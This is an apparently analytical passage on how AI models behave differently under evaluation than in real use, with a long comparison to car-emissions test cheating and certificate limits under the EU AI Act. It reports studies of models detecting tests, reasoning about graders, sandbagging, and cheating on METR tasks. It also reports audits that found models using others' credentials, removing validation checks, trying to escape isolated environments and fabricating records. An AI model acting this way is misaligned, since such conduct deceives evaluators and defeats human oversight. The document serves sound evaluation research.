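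These figures could have another explanation, such as the more confusing test cases also being harder. Hsu and Arnesen's second experiment provides stronger evidence because they varied what they told the models. Telling a model only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the correct objective substantially improved its results, and telling it the wrong one made them substantially worse. This shows that a model's beliefs about a test can change the result, but not how much of the gap they explain. The test cases and real cases were only approximately matched, and the sample of six models was small.

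OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published a month later, adds that models with better test scores still tended to do better in real use, so the test was somewhat useful for ranking models. However, a pass mark requires more than a ranking, because with gaps of this size, a model that respects warnings 80 per cent of the time in use could score from about 43 to 70 per cent in the test.

A week after the OpenAI study, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, described a small experiment with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The results pointed to the effect people usually fear, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. The model was given a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat, and it took the shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when one line was added at the top of the prompt,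 "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

The post calls these results very tentative, since the work took a couple of days and covered one environment and one wording. But there were other signs that Fable 5.2 might be avoiding recognisable traps. On a benchmark made up of such traps, it cheated about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the next best model. Yet in an ordinary programming task, it exploited the flaws and misdescribed some of its own solutions.

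The two results may be compatible. The added line announces a test and also indicates that the test is about conduct, so it may have worked the same way as stating the correct objective did in the OpenAI study.

### What the model thinks the grader wants

Other experiments support the idea that a model's guess about what is being tested matters more than whether it recognises a test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* looked at how the open model Qwen3-32B reasoned about requests from a safety dataset called FORTRESS. The model was 24 to 46 percentage points more likely to comply when it reasoned that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it reasoned that the user was testing its boundaries, although it had recognised a test in both cases.

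Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests with varied framing. On average, the models complied with 18.0 per cent of the unframed requests. Compliance fell to 13.2 per cent when the prompt stated that a grader would assess the answer, and to 12.2 per cent when it stated that the situation was real. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance in a few models, by 30 percentage points in one case. Only 21 of the 140 effects on individual models were statistically significant.

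Nayan and colleagues conclude that a test gives an optimistic upper bound on how safely a model will behave in use. Their averages don't quite support this, since the models were most careful when told that the situation was real. Telling a model this is a poor substitute for observing it in real use, but the OpenAI study, which did look at real use, also found that models can behave better outside a test than in it.

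In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) trace how a version of OpenAI's o3 model came to reason about graders. They use "metagaming" for any reasoning about how someone will reward, grade or monitor the model. During training meant only to improve its abilities, the share of alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it was in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, though OpenAI had not trained it on such tests.

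This did not always change its behaviour. In one test, the model fills in a private survey about upgrades it might receive, then has to give a copy to a safety board that will reject it if the answers seem too power-seeking. The test checks whether the model falsifies the copy. During training, the model reasoned more and more about oversight and rewards, but at the end it misbehaved about as often as at the start. So a high rate of stated awareness does not by itself show that a test result is wrong, or in which direction it errs.

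Apollo Research and OpenAI later tried to change what models believed about the grader by training two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the company's leaders valued honesty but the grader rewarded finishing the task, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a certain file, in a task it could complete only by editing that file. The Chinese outlet 钛媒体 (TMTPost), in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026), reports that a late training version of o3 broke the promise in 87 per cent of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 9 per cent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty.

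Anthropic deliberately produced an extreme case, called Hacker Opus, by training a version of Claude on the worst training tasks it could find, many of them faulty or impossible. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, this model cheated on graded tasks but refused ordinary users' requests for help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved only when it was told in the prompt that it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible. An auditor who made the grading obvious would see much worse behaviour than customers would, so a model like this could produce a negative gap.

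### Awareness that leaves no trace

Most of the evidence so far depends on models mentioning tests in their written reasoning, but models may notice tests without mentioning them. The LessWrong post *where we are on evaluation awareness* cites Anthropic's Mythos model, which behaved as if it had recognised a test although its reasoning did not mention one. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no stated awareness in most of the open models it examined, and points out that monitoring only a model's output misses awareness that the model acts on but does not state.

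Better behaviour after training is also hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify logs, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent between the end of capability training and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had instead learned to stop writing down its thoughts about the grader.

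Models sometimes suspect a test in real use too. The models in the OpenAI study mentioned a test in up to 23.5 per cent of real cases, whereas Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01 per cent of a sample of Codex conversations inside OpenAI. The studies used different models and definitions, but much of the difference may come from the situations they covered. The OpenAI study looked only at moments when an agent met something like a warning, and warnings may make a model suspicious. If so, s and u have to be measured in the situations that matter, because an average over all traffic would be misleading.

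Evaluation awareness can also keep evaluators from reaching a verdict. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reports that Apollo Research tested early versions of the model and saw no egregious misconduct, but that the model often said it was being tested. Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, so it declined to give a formal assessment. A certification regime that allows only pass or fail cannot record this result. If developers could treat a missing assessment as a sign that nothing was wrong, evaluators would have less reason to be so careful.

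### Underperforming and cheating

Some tests check whether a model can do something dangerous, such as help make a weapon, and a low score is reassuring. A model can therefore make itself look safer by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report says a model might do this to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. People could also instruct a model to sandbag.

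Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a test in which o3 learns that it will not be released if it scores above a threshold. They also ran a reversed version in which a low score would block release. During training, the model's reasoning about evaluation increased only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. The released o3 misbehaved in 10.8 per cent of samples in this test, up from 1.7 per cent at the end of the ability training. This is a small share of samples in an artificial scenario. However, general confusion about tests is an unlikely explanation for the extra reasoning, because the reasoning did not increase in the reversed version.

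A model can also get a high score that it hasn't earned. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. It normally summarises such results as a 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports, and its time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored those runs:

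| How METR treated runs with cheating | 50 per cent time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours |
| Discarded | too uncertain to use |

The first figure is too low if the model could have completed some of those tasks honestly, and the second is too high if it could not. Discarding the runs lost data from some of the most informative tasks. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. If a test regime had set a limit of, for example, 40 hours, the choice of scoring rule would have determined whether the model was within the limit or far above it, and few readers of the certificate would know about that rule.

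A model can cheat without thinking that it is being tested. OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol redo real coding tasks from its employees, and in about one task in 400 the model did something that a reasonable user would strongly object to. Some of what METR saw may therefore be how the model generally behaves.

Testers can look for cheating, but they will miss some of it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes an AI monitor that reads a model's reasoning and actions, and it treats the rates the monitor finds as lower bounds. In one cyber test that was impossible to solve because of a setup mistake, a model trying to cheat wrote and ran code on an external service, which the final score alone would not have shown.

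### Making tests harder to recognise

Making tests more realistic can narrow the gap by reducing s. Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on real internal transcripts and supports them with realistic infrastructure. For models that work for long periods, OpenAI wants tests to match the variety and length of real tasks. It built some tests from failures in real use and found that models that improved on them also behaved more safely in use.

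A cheaper option for the retailer's auditor is to have testers pose as customers, placing real orders on the live service and asking for real refunds. The agent would then have few clues that it was being tested. This works for finding rude replies and wrong refunds, but nobody would want to test for a dangerous failure on a live service.

A test that seemed real to one generation of models may also be obvious to the next, because newer models are better at noticing inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that look deliberately placed. A developer who reuses a fixed test on a new model can therefore get a different result even if both models would behave the same way in use. Testers who make the scenario more realistic may be improving the wrong details. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended more on how plausible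 the task was than on how realistic the scenario was.

Developers can instead try to make models less aware that they are being tested. The survey *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* lists limiting what models learn about evaluations in training and suppressing awareness directly. Direct suppression usually means altering a model's internal activity, which most outside auditors cannot do. It also tends to treat awareness as a single quantity, although the Qwen3-32B results suggest that different beliefs about a test have very different effects. Penalising a model for reasoning about tests is riskier because the model may only get better at avoiding detection, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn.

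Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose changing u instead, by making real use look like a test. The gap shrinks as u approaches s, and a model that misbehaves only when it is sure it isn't being tested would have fewer opportunities. So far this is only a forum proposal. It would also backfire with models that behave worse when they suspect a test, as the six OpenAI models did.

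### Comparing with real use

A tester who measures behaviour in real use doesn't need to know s or u. Hsu and Arnesen say that OpenAI is starting to directly track the gap between behaviour in tests and in use. A tester could correct for this gap if it were stable, but it ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 points across six models from one company, which suggests it may not be.

This comparison is only possible once people are using the system. Before release, the replayed conversations that Williams and colleagues use to forecast behaviour are a partial substitute. However, Infobae notes OpenAI's warning that even these can seem artificial if the simulated tools give inconsistent answers. Replacing the last few messages of an old conversation also doesn't fully disguise where it came from. When Li and colleagues had models rewrite up to nine of the final messages, the original writer still influenced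 the scores.

Outside auditors generally cannot see real conversations. OpenAI acknowledges that privacy usually prevents companies from sharing them, so the most informative evidence often stays with the company that built the model. Public collections such as WildChat can substitute for this evidence, but mainly for ordinary chat.

### Searching for failures

OpenAI's December 2026 account describes adversarial auditing, a third method alongside fixed tests and observation, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for ways to make a model misbehave. Infobae reports that the agents found, among other things, models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed validation checks that were in their way, tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user.

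An auditing agent looks for situations that a fixed test did not include, so the model cannot prepare for a known set of questions. The model may still realise that it is being tested, as easily as it would in a scripted test. A failure found in an audit is still useful evidence because it shows that the model behaves this way in at least one situation. The developer can then look for the same behaviour in its logs.

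РБК-Украина's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* points out that audits do not show how often a failure occurs in use. Their results also depend on the auditors' access and resources. Five failures found with a large budget may be less worrying than one found with a small budget. If an audit finds nothing, a reader needs to know how long the auditing agents searched, what they could see and whether the model seemed to notice them.

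## What happened when car emissions were certified on a fixed test

Car regulators relied on a fixed emissions test for decades. In 2015 they found that a large manufacturer had programmed its cars to recognise the test. Europe has since tried several ways to reduce the difference between laboratory and road emissions. These methods resemble the proposals for AI, and some have produced measurements.

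### A public drive cycle

To approve a new model, a tester puts a car on a chassis dynamometer, which holds it in place while its wheels turn against resistance. The car then follows a prescribed series of speeds, called the drive cycle, while instruments measure its exhaust. The American FTP-75 cycle imitates a city trip with frequent stops. It lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles.

*How They Did It*, by Contag, Li and colleagues, points out that authorities standardise and publish the test conditions so that an independent party can run the test fairly. Publishing them also tells manufacturers exactly which conditions count. An engineer who has to trade emissions against power, fuel economy or the life of a part can make the engine clean during the test cycle and favour the other goals the rest of the time. This is colloquially called "cycle beating".

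Even without clever software, a car can pass a fixed test and exceed the emissions limit in other conditions. In the early 1990s, testers ran cars with the air conditioning off. General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on, which cured a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions above the limit. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

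### How Volkswagen's software recognised the test

Under US law, such a mechanism is a defeat device if it makes emission controls less effective in conditions drivers can reasonably expect to meet. The law allows exceptions, such as for starting the engine or protecting it from damage.

Feeding exhaust gas back into Volkswagen's diesel engines reduced nitrogen oxides but produced more soot, which wore out the filter that caught it. According to a complaint by New York's attorney general that Contag and colleagues cite, the filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles, but Volkswagen had to meet a standard of 120,000.

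Contag and colleagues worked out from the engine software and its documentation how the car decided whether it was being tested:

1. When the engine starts, the software checks that the air pressure and the temperatures of the coolant, fuel and oil are within wide limits. If they are, it selects the low-emission mode.
2. It then tracks how far the car has travelled and how much time has passed since it first exceeded a certain speed.
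3. It compares these figures with up to seven pairs of curves. Each pair gives the shortest and longest distance that a car following a particular test could have covered by that time.
4. Once the car has strayed outside every pair of curves, the software rules out a test and switches to its normal mode, with weaker emission controls.

The software therefore treated a trip as a test until the driving showed otherwise. If it mistook a real trip for a test, the car only ran cleaner than necessary for a few miles, but mistaking a test for a real trip could have lost Volkswagen its approval. In the notation used earlier for AI models, *s* was close to 1, and *u* could be well above zero at the start of a trip without harming the company.

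Volkswagen's device became more elaborate. The documents from 2005 show no test profiles, those from 2007 show five, and those from 2009 show seven. In December 2014, after California started investigating, some Passat software also began to check the angle of the steering wheel.

Contag and colleagues wrote a program to search for the curves and found a potential defeat device in 406 of 926 software images. They also found a much simpler device in the Fiat 500X. The car cleans out its nitrogen oxide trap less often from 26 minutes and 40 seconds after the engine starts, regardless of how it is being driven. Most laboratory tests are short, so a timer can be enough to distinguish them from normal driving. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a laboratory test.

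### The measurements that exposed it

A small study found the excess emissions without access to the software. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014) put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned the work.

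On the road, one car emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times. The third was at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, where it emitted about ten times as much. Yet the two worst cars had passed the official test cycle in the California regulator's laboratory, emitting roughly half and a third of the limit. Cold starts could not explain the difference, because the engines were already warm during the road tests.

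Repeating the official test would not have exposed the problem, because an independent tester who runs a known test cycle correctly gets the same misleading result as the manufacturer. ICCT (2015) found that US regulators retested about 15 per cent of vehicles, while European regulators did no confirmatory testing. Volkswagen still sold the cars in the United States for years despite the retesting there.

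A road test can also miss excess emissions. Thompson and colleagues drove the second car nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, and on average it emitted six times the limit. But on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour it was below the limit, so it would have passed a test limited to those conditions. Thompson and colleagues restricted their conclusions to the three cars. High readings also could not prove intent, since a badly designed emission system might produce them.

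The work was cheap, with an award of about $69,000 after an initial proposal of about $194,000, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). ICCT (2014) combined the American results with European ones in an analysis of 15 cars and 97 trips. Nearly all the organisations that supplied the European data were among those advising the European Commission on a new on-road test, so Europe had started on this remedy before the scandal.

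On 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued Volkswagen a notice of violation, alleging emissions of up to 40 times the standard. The notice covered about 482,000 cars, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The agency later added cars with larger engines, bringing the total to about 590,000, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. A week after the first notice, the agency announced that it would start screening for defeat devices. In January 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, plus $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

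### The lawful gap

Fuel use and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions also differed between the laboratory and the road, mostly for reasons that were legal. The ICCT, which has tracked this gap for years, defines it as the percentage by which real emissions exceed the official figure. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) puts the gap at 4 per cent for cars registered in 2001 and about 37 per cent for those registered in 2016, based on drivers who log their fuel on a German website. An earlier ICCT update, reported in Sonnenseite's *Real-world vehicle fuel consumption gap in Europe at all-time high*, gave 42 per cent.

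An earlier report in the ICCT's series, *From Laboratory to Road* (2015), attributes more than half of the gap at that time to flexibility in how manufacturers could carry out the dynamometer test, and about a tenth to technologies such as stop-start systems, which affect emissions differently in the test and in everyday driving. European law limits each manufacturer's average CO2 emissions as measured in the laboratory, so manufacturers had a strong reason to use that flexibility.

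Europe's first response to this gap was a better fixed test. The Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP) began to replace the old European cycle in September 2017. An ICCT researcher quoted in CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017) warned that it had new loopholes and called for road tests of CO2 as well. A later ICCT press release reports that the new procedure lowered the gap for 2018 cars from 33 to 8 per cent, but that the gap had risen to 14 per cent by 2022. Over those four years, official emissions fell by about 7.3 per cent, while emissions on the road fell by only 2.3 per cent.

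The European carmakers' association, ACEA, disputed this trend. Its spokesperson says in Euractiv's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds* that laboratory tests mainly let customers compare cars, and that real fuel use depends on traffic, terrain, weather and driving style. The spokesperson adds that official road data did not go back far enough to show a trend.

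The point about comparison is reasonable, because a gap that was the same for every car would barely affect comparisons between them. It is a weaker defence of a limit on total emissions, because a growing gap lets manufacturers meet the limit without reducing emissions by the same amount. Fuel-card records in the Government of the Netherlands' *Real world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (2025) add support for the trend, showing the gap growing again from 2022 for petrol and diesel cars. But the newest official data show only a small increase for cars without a plug, from 18 per cent for those registered in 2021 to 19 per cent for those registered in 2023.

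### What Europe added to the laboratory test

Manufacturers still know the new test cycle in advance. The other European reforms added road tests, required manufacturers to disclose more, and introduced checks on cars after approval.

Since September 2017, new types of car have also had to pass a road test with portable equipment for pollutants such as nitrogen oxides. Driver, traffic and weather vary within set limits, so the trip doesn't follow a fixed curve of time and distance. It lasts at least 90 minutes, longer than Fiat's timer. The law multiplies the laboratory limit by a conformity factor to allow for measurement error and, initially, to give manufacturers time to adapt. For nitrogen oxides, the factor was 2.1 at first and 1.43 from 2020. A diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre could therefore emit 168 on the road, and later 114. The road test covers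 more conditions than the laboratory test, but driving outside the set limits, such as on very steep roads, remains untested.

Since 2016 manufacturers have also had to describe and justify their auxiliary emission strategies to the approval authority, including the conditions in which software changes how the emission controls work. American law already required something similar, but Volkswagen left its software out of its applications. Disclosure gives regulators a list of conditions to test if the manufacturer is honest, and makes it easier to punish a dishonest manufacturer, but someone still has to look for undisclosed strategies.

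Regulation (EU) 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, provides for some of that searching. National authorities must check vehicles already on the market. The Commission can also test cars itself, order recalls and impose fines of up to €30,000 per vehicle. Without reading the code, testers can look for a suspicious strategy by changing one condition at a time and watching for an unexplained jump in emissions. ICCT's *VW defeat devices* presents a white paper with a seven-step method for detecting such jumps through vehicle testing, applied to two Mercedes-Benz cars.

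The road test, the disclosure duty and the market checks came within a few years of each other, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the fall in nitrogen oxide emissions. The fourth reform, collecting fuel data from cars in use, directly measures the gap between fuel use in the test and on the road.

Since 2021 new cars with combustion engines, including plug-in hybrids, have had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use and mileage. Workshops read it during repairs, and since 2023 inspectors have read it too, provided the owner consents. The Commission compares the data with the official values, and the European Environment Agency publishes the results. Díaz and colleagues used records from about 8 million cars registered between 2021 and 2023. For cars without a plug, the gap was six or seven percentage points larger than in the fuel logs volunteers had entered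 on websites, which had therefore understated it.

### What the fuel meters showed about plug-in hybrids

A plug-in hybrid can run on a battery charged from the mains or on a combustion engine. Those registered in 2021 emitted 265 per cent more CO2 than their official value, according to the ICCT analysis by Díaz and colleagues. The excess was 323 per cent for 2022 and 401 per cent for 2023, which put emissions at about five times the official value. Transport & Environment's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports six times the official value in the 2024 data. The group campaigns for stricter rules, but its figure continues the trend in the ICCT analysis.

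The main error was in an assumption about how people use plug-in hybrids. The procedure combines emissions from electric and engine driving into one official value, using an assumed share of electric driving. Suppose a car emits 150 grams per kilometre on its engine and nothing on its battery. If the assumed electric share is 80 per cent, the official value is 30 grams. If the actual share is 25 per cent, the car emits 112.5 grams, or 3.75 times the official value. A new model with a larger battery might get an assumed share of 85 per cent and an official value of 22.5 grams. If the actual share stays at 25 per cent, the new model also emits 112.5 grams on the road, which is five times its official value.

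A test can measure every condition accurately and still give a badly wrong total if it weights the conditions wrongly. The retailer's auditor would get such a total by testing the agent in English and Polish but guessing wrongly how many customers use each language.

The Commission drew a similar conclusion from its first data. CarExpert's *The green tech thats more than three times dirtier* quotes the Commission as saying that drivers were not charging the cars and using electric power as often as assumed. A revised assumption is now being phased in, with a further adjustment due in 2027. The change is expected to narrow the gap, according to the Dutch government's report.

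Correcting the emissions figures for plug-in hybrids makes it harder for manufacturers to meet their CO2 targets. Öko-Institut's *Regulatory adjustments for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* (2025) notes that these cars help them considerably in meeting the targets. Transport & Environment's *Smoke screen* says the industry wants to reverse the correction. The Commission also has to assess a mechanism that, from 2030, would adjust each manufacturer's emissions for the gap between test and real-world values. Díaz and colleagues think the data would allow the mechanism to start in 2027.

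The delay matters because the limits still use official values. Between 2018 and 2023, the average official emissions of new cars, excluding zero-emission vehicles, fell by 16 per cent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 1 per cent.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Contag and colleagues argue that regulators in many fields, such as autonomous driving, will have to certify complex systems whose makers have a large financial incentive to cheat. They think black-box testing is too easy to evade and want regulators to be able to analyse the software itself.

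The comparison holds best where an AI developer knows the test regime in advance and an outside auditor has only black-box access. The lawful gap may be the closer precedent, because most AI developers can prepare for a published benchmark without cheating. If they keep choosing whatever raises the score, the score can improve much faster than the behaviour it is meant to measure, as happened with official CO2 values.

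People wrote Volkswagen's defeat device on purpose, so investigators could look for documents, motives and a block of code with a particular function, and prosecutors could charge those responsible. When a language model learns to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it, its developer may know no more than the auditor, and there may be no separate block of code to find. Fines for deception would give the developer little reason to look for behaviour it has never noticed. A duty to search for it might work better, and an honest developer has its own reasons to cooperate.

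Nitrogen oxides can also be measured in grams with a portable analyser, in any car on any road, and a gram is the same amount wherever the car emits it. No single quantity measures an AI system's behaviour, so somebody has to decide which refunds were wrong, which refusals were excessive and how to weigh one against the other. The answers may change with the context.

The fuel meters need to report little more than fuel and distance, whereas a comparable record of an AI agent's conduct might contain private conversations. Averages are also more informative for cars, because the harm from CO2 depends on the total. Eight million fuel records can establish that total quite well, but an AI system could have a good average and still cause most of its harm in a single conversation.

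## Limiting a certificate to tested conditions and renewing it after changes

The retailer's auditor could limit the certificate to the tested conditions. It would state that this version of the agent handles refunds acceptably in English, in conversations of up to six turns, with the order and refund tools, and that the certificate covers nothing else. The retailer would then have to keep the agent within those limits, because stating them in the certificate doesn't enforce them.

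### Stating where a system may operate

Engineers who build driverless vehicles call such limits an operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions for which they designed a system and an authority approved it. Suppose an airport wants a driverless shuttle between two terminals:

1. The developer names the conditions: one route, speeds of up to 50 km/h, no snow or ice, and visibility of at least 60 metres.
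2. The developer tests the shuttle inside those conditions, including near their edges, such as in fog that cuts visibility to 60 metres.
3. In service, the shuttle keeps checking that the conditions still hold, using its position, a thermometer and the range of its own sensors.
4. If a condition no longer holds, the shuttle falls back to a safe state. It slows down, pulls over and calls an operator.

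The limits in step 1 have to leave enough margin for the fallback in step 4. At 50 km/h, a shuttle that takes a second to react and brakes gently, at 3 metres per second squared, needs about 46 metres to stop. With a visibility limit of 40 metres, it could be within its approved conditions and still be unable to stop for an obstacle it had just detected. The fallback also needs testing, because the shuttle will use it when conditions are getting worse, possibly in a tunnel.

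Instruments can measure most of the shuttle's conditions, but someone must first identify which conditions to measure. Levy and Perl model their proposed certificate, which also fixes a range of inputs, on aviation. The software standard DO-178 requires developers to show that a system performs its function under all foreseeable conditions, and Levy and Perl report that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure of software that met the standard. That record excludes crashes in which the software correctly followed a flawed specification. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the flight-control software did what its designers had specified, but the specification relied on a single sensor, which gave false readings.

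A medical device's indications for use name the condition it diagnoses or treats and the patients it is for. A program that looks for skin cancer in photographs might be indicated only for adults. In the United States, a doctor may generally still use it on a child if that seems right for the patient. The doctor therefore carries out steps 3 and 4, and has reason to do so carefully because of medical training and possible liability. A customer who writes to the retailer's agent in Polish has no such training or liability, and may not know that the certificate exists.

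Under the EU's AI Act, a system's intended purpose is the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as described in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation (European Commission, *Article 3*). Providers of high-risk systems must also consider the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems. However, the definition of intended purpose does not require the system to detect when someone uses it for something else.

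### Systems with no natural boundary

People use the same chat assistant to plan a holiday and to compare job applicants, so it has no obvious domain. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use, the intended purpose would include high-risk uses, particularly if these are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding these uses in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

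The draft is not binding and does not solve the testing problem. A provider that accepts such a broad purpose would have to show that its assistant meets the requirements for every high-risk use within that purpose, such as marking exams or screening job applicants. Most providers will probably prefer to exclude those uses more convincingly.

The boundary is easier to find in products built on a general-purpose system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that uses such a system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it did not change the model, and an auditor can test the tool for its stated purpose. The case is less clear if the company gives all its employees a general assistant and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or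 compare candidates. CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users of general-purpose systems into providers of high-risk ones.

Agents make this harder because an agent might start ranking job applicants as one step in a larger task that nobody thought of as recruitment. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the draft guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. But CERRE doubts that the Act's rule on changed purposes suits a system whose purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because no one has made a decision that the rule could apply to.

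An auditor could also limit the certificate to one kind of harm, such as help with biological weapons. This narrows the claim, but people can still ask for that help in any language and in many different ways, so most of the untested conditions remain.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can enforce some limits exactly: it can count the turns in a conversation, block unapproved tools and prevent a different version of the model from running. It is harder to tell whether a complaint resembles the ones the auditor used. A runtime detector estimates this by scoring how much each input differs from familiar ones, for example by comparing the model's internal representation of it with those of the test conversations. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector raises an alarm and a staff member takes over.

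The detector can miss an unfamiliar input or raise a false alarm about a familiar one. Suppose that 2 per cent of the retailer's conversations are unfamiliar, and that the detector misses 20 per cent of these and stops 5 per cent of the familiar ones. Out of 100,000 conversations, 2,000 are unfamiliar, and the detector stops 1,600 of them and misses 400. It also stops 4,900 of the 98,000 familiar conversations. Staff therefore have to handle 6,500 conversations, about three-quarters of which are false alarms.

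The agent keeps 93,500 conversations, of which 0.43 per cent are unfamiliar. If its failure rate on familiar conversations is at most 0.1 per cent, the worst-case rate for the conversations it keeps is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 2.1 per cent without the detector. A more lenient threshold would save staff time but let more unfamiliar conversations through:

| Per 100,000 conversations | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
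|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 20% | 50% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 1% |
| Conversations that go to staff | 6,500 | 1,980 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 25% | 51% |
| Unfamiliar conversations left with the agent | 400 | 1,000 |
| Worst-case failure rate | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The rarer unfamiliar inputs are, the more likely an alarm is to be false. If only 0.1 per cent of conversations were unfamiliar, the strict detector would raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. With about 98 in 100 alarms false, staff may stop checking them carefully.

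The miss rate is also the hardest of these numbers to measure. A tester needs a sample of unfamiliar inputs but can collect only the kinds that someone has thought of. A detector that catches 80 per cent of Polish conversations may catch far fewer fraud attempts in English, because fraudsters have reason to sound like ordinary customers. The worst-case rates in the table are valid only if the miss rates are accurate.

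An agent also needs a safe state to fall back to. If the detector stops it between cancelling an order and paying the refund, the customer may end up with neither the goods nor the money. The software should finish or reverse the pending action before it hands over control, and the auditor should test that it does.

### What can change after the assessment

Limiting a certificate to tested conditions does not help if the system has changed since the auditor tested it. The AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that was not foreseen or planned in the first conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the assessed purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage, treats the changed system as new and sets a slightly lower threshold by including any change that "may affect" compliance.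 Its examples are a new operating system and a new software architecture.

CERRE applies this to a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later also uses it to decide on promotions, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds video analysis. Together these changes probably amount to a substantial modification. Single changes are harder to classify. The table follows CERRE's analysis and suggested criteria where available. The entries for permissions and memory are inferences from the legal text.

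| Change to a high-risk system | Does it create a new system under the AI Act? |
|---|---|
| New weights, for example because the vendor swaps the underlying model | Depends on whether the first assessment anticipated it |
| Fine-tuning or retraining | Unclear for fresh data of the same kind; more likely for new kinds of data |
| New system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) | Likely if it unlocks new capabilities |
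| New tools | Likely if they create new or greater risks |
| Wider permissions | No specific rule; likely if people oversee fewer of the system's actions |
| Memory of earlier conversations | Unclear; the Act exempts planned learning, which might include memory |
| Combination with other AI systems or agents | Unclear if each system stays within its own assessment |
| New user population | Likely if it brings in another use listed in Annex III; unclear within the same use |

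In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still working on guidelines for substantial modification. CERRE suggests that they list changes that do and do not qualify, as European guidance on medical software already does.

Routine updates can change behaviour greatly without changing the score on a fixed test, as the rates of extremist replies from successive OpenAI models showed. Even adding one line to a prompt can matter for one version of a model but hardly affect the previous one, as in the small experiment with Claude Fable 5.2. So an auditor cannot judge the effect of a change by its size, and may not detect it by repeating the old test.

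A system can also fail because another system changes. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates a patient's risk before surgery. System B uses that score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and System C uses it to set how readily it raises an alarm on the ward. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds. A's vendor then recalibrates A on newer patients, under a plan that the first assessment covered, and A becomes more accurate for elderly people.

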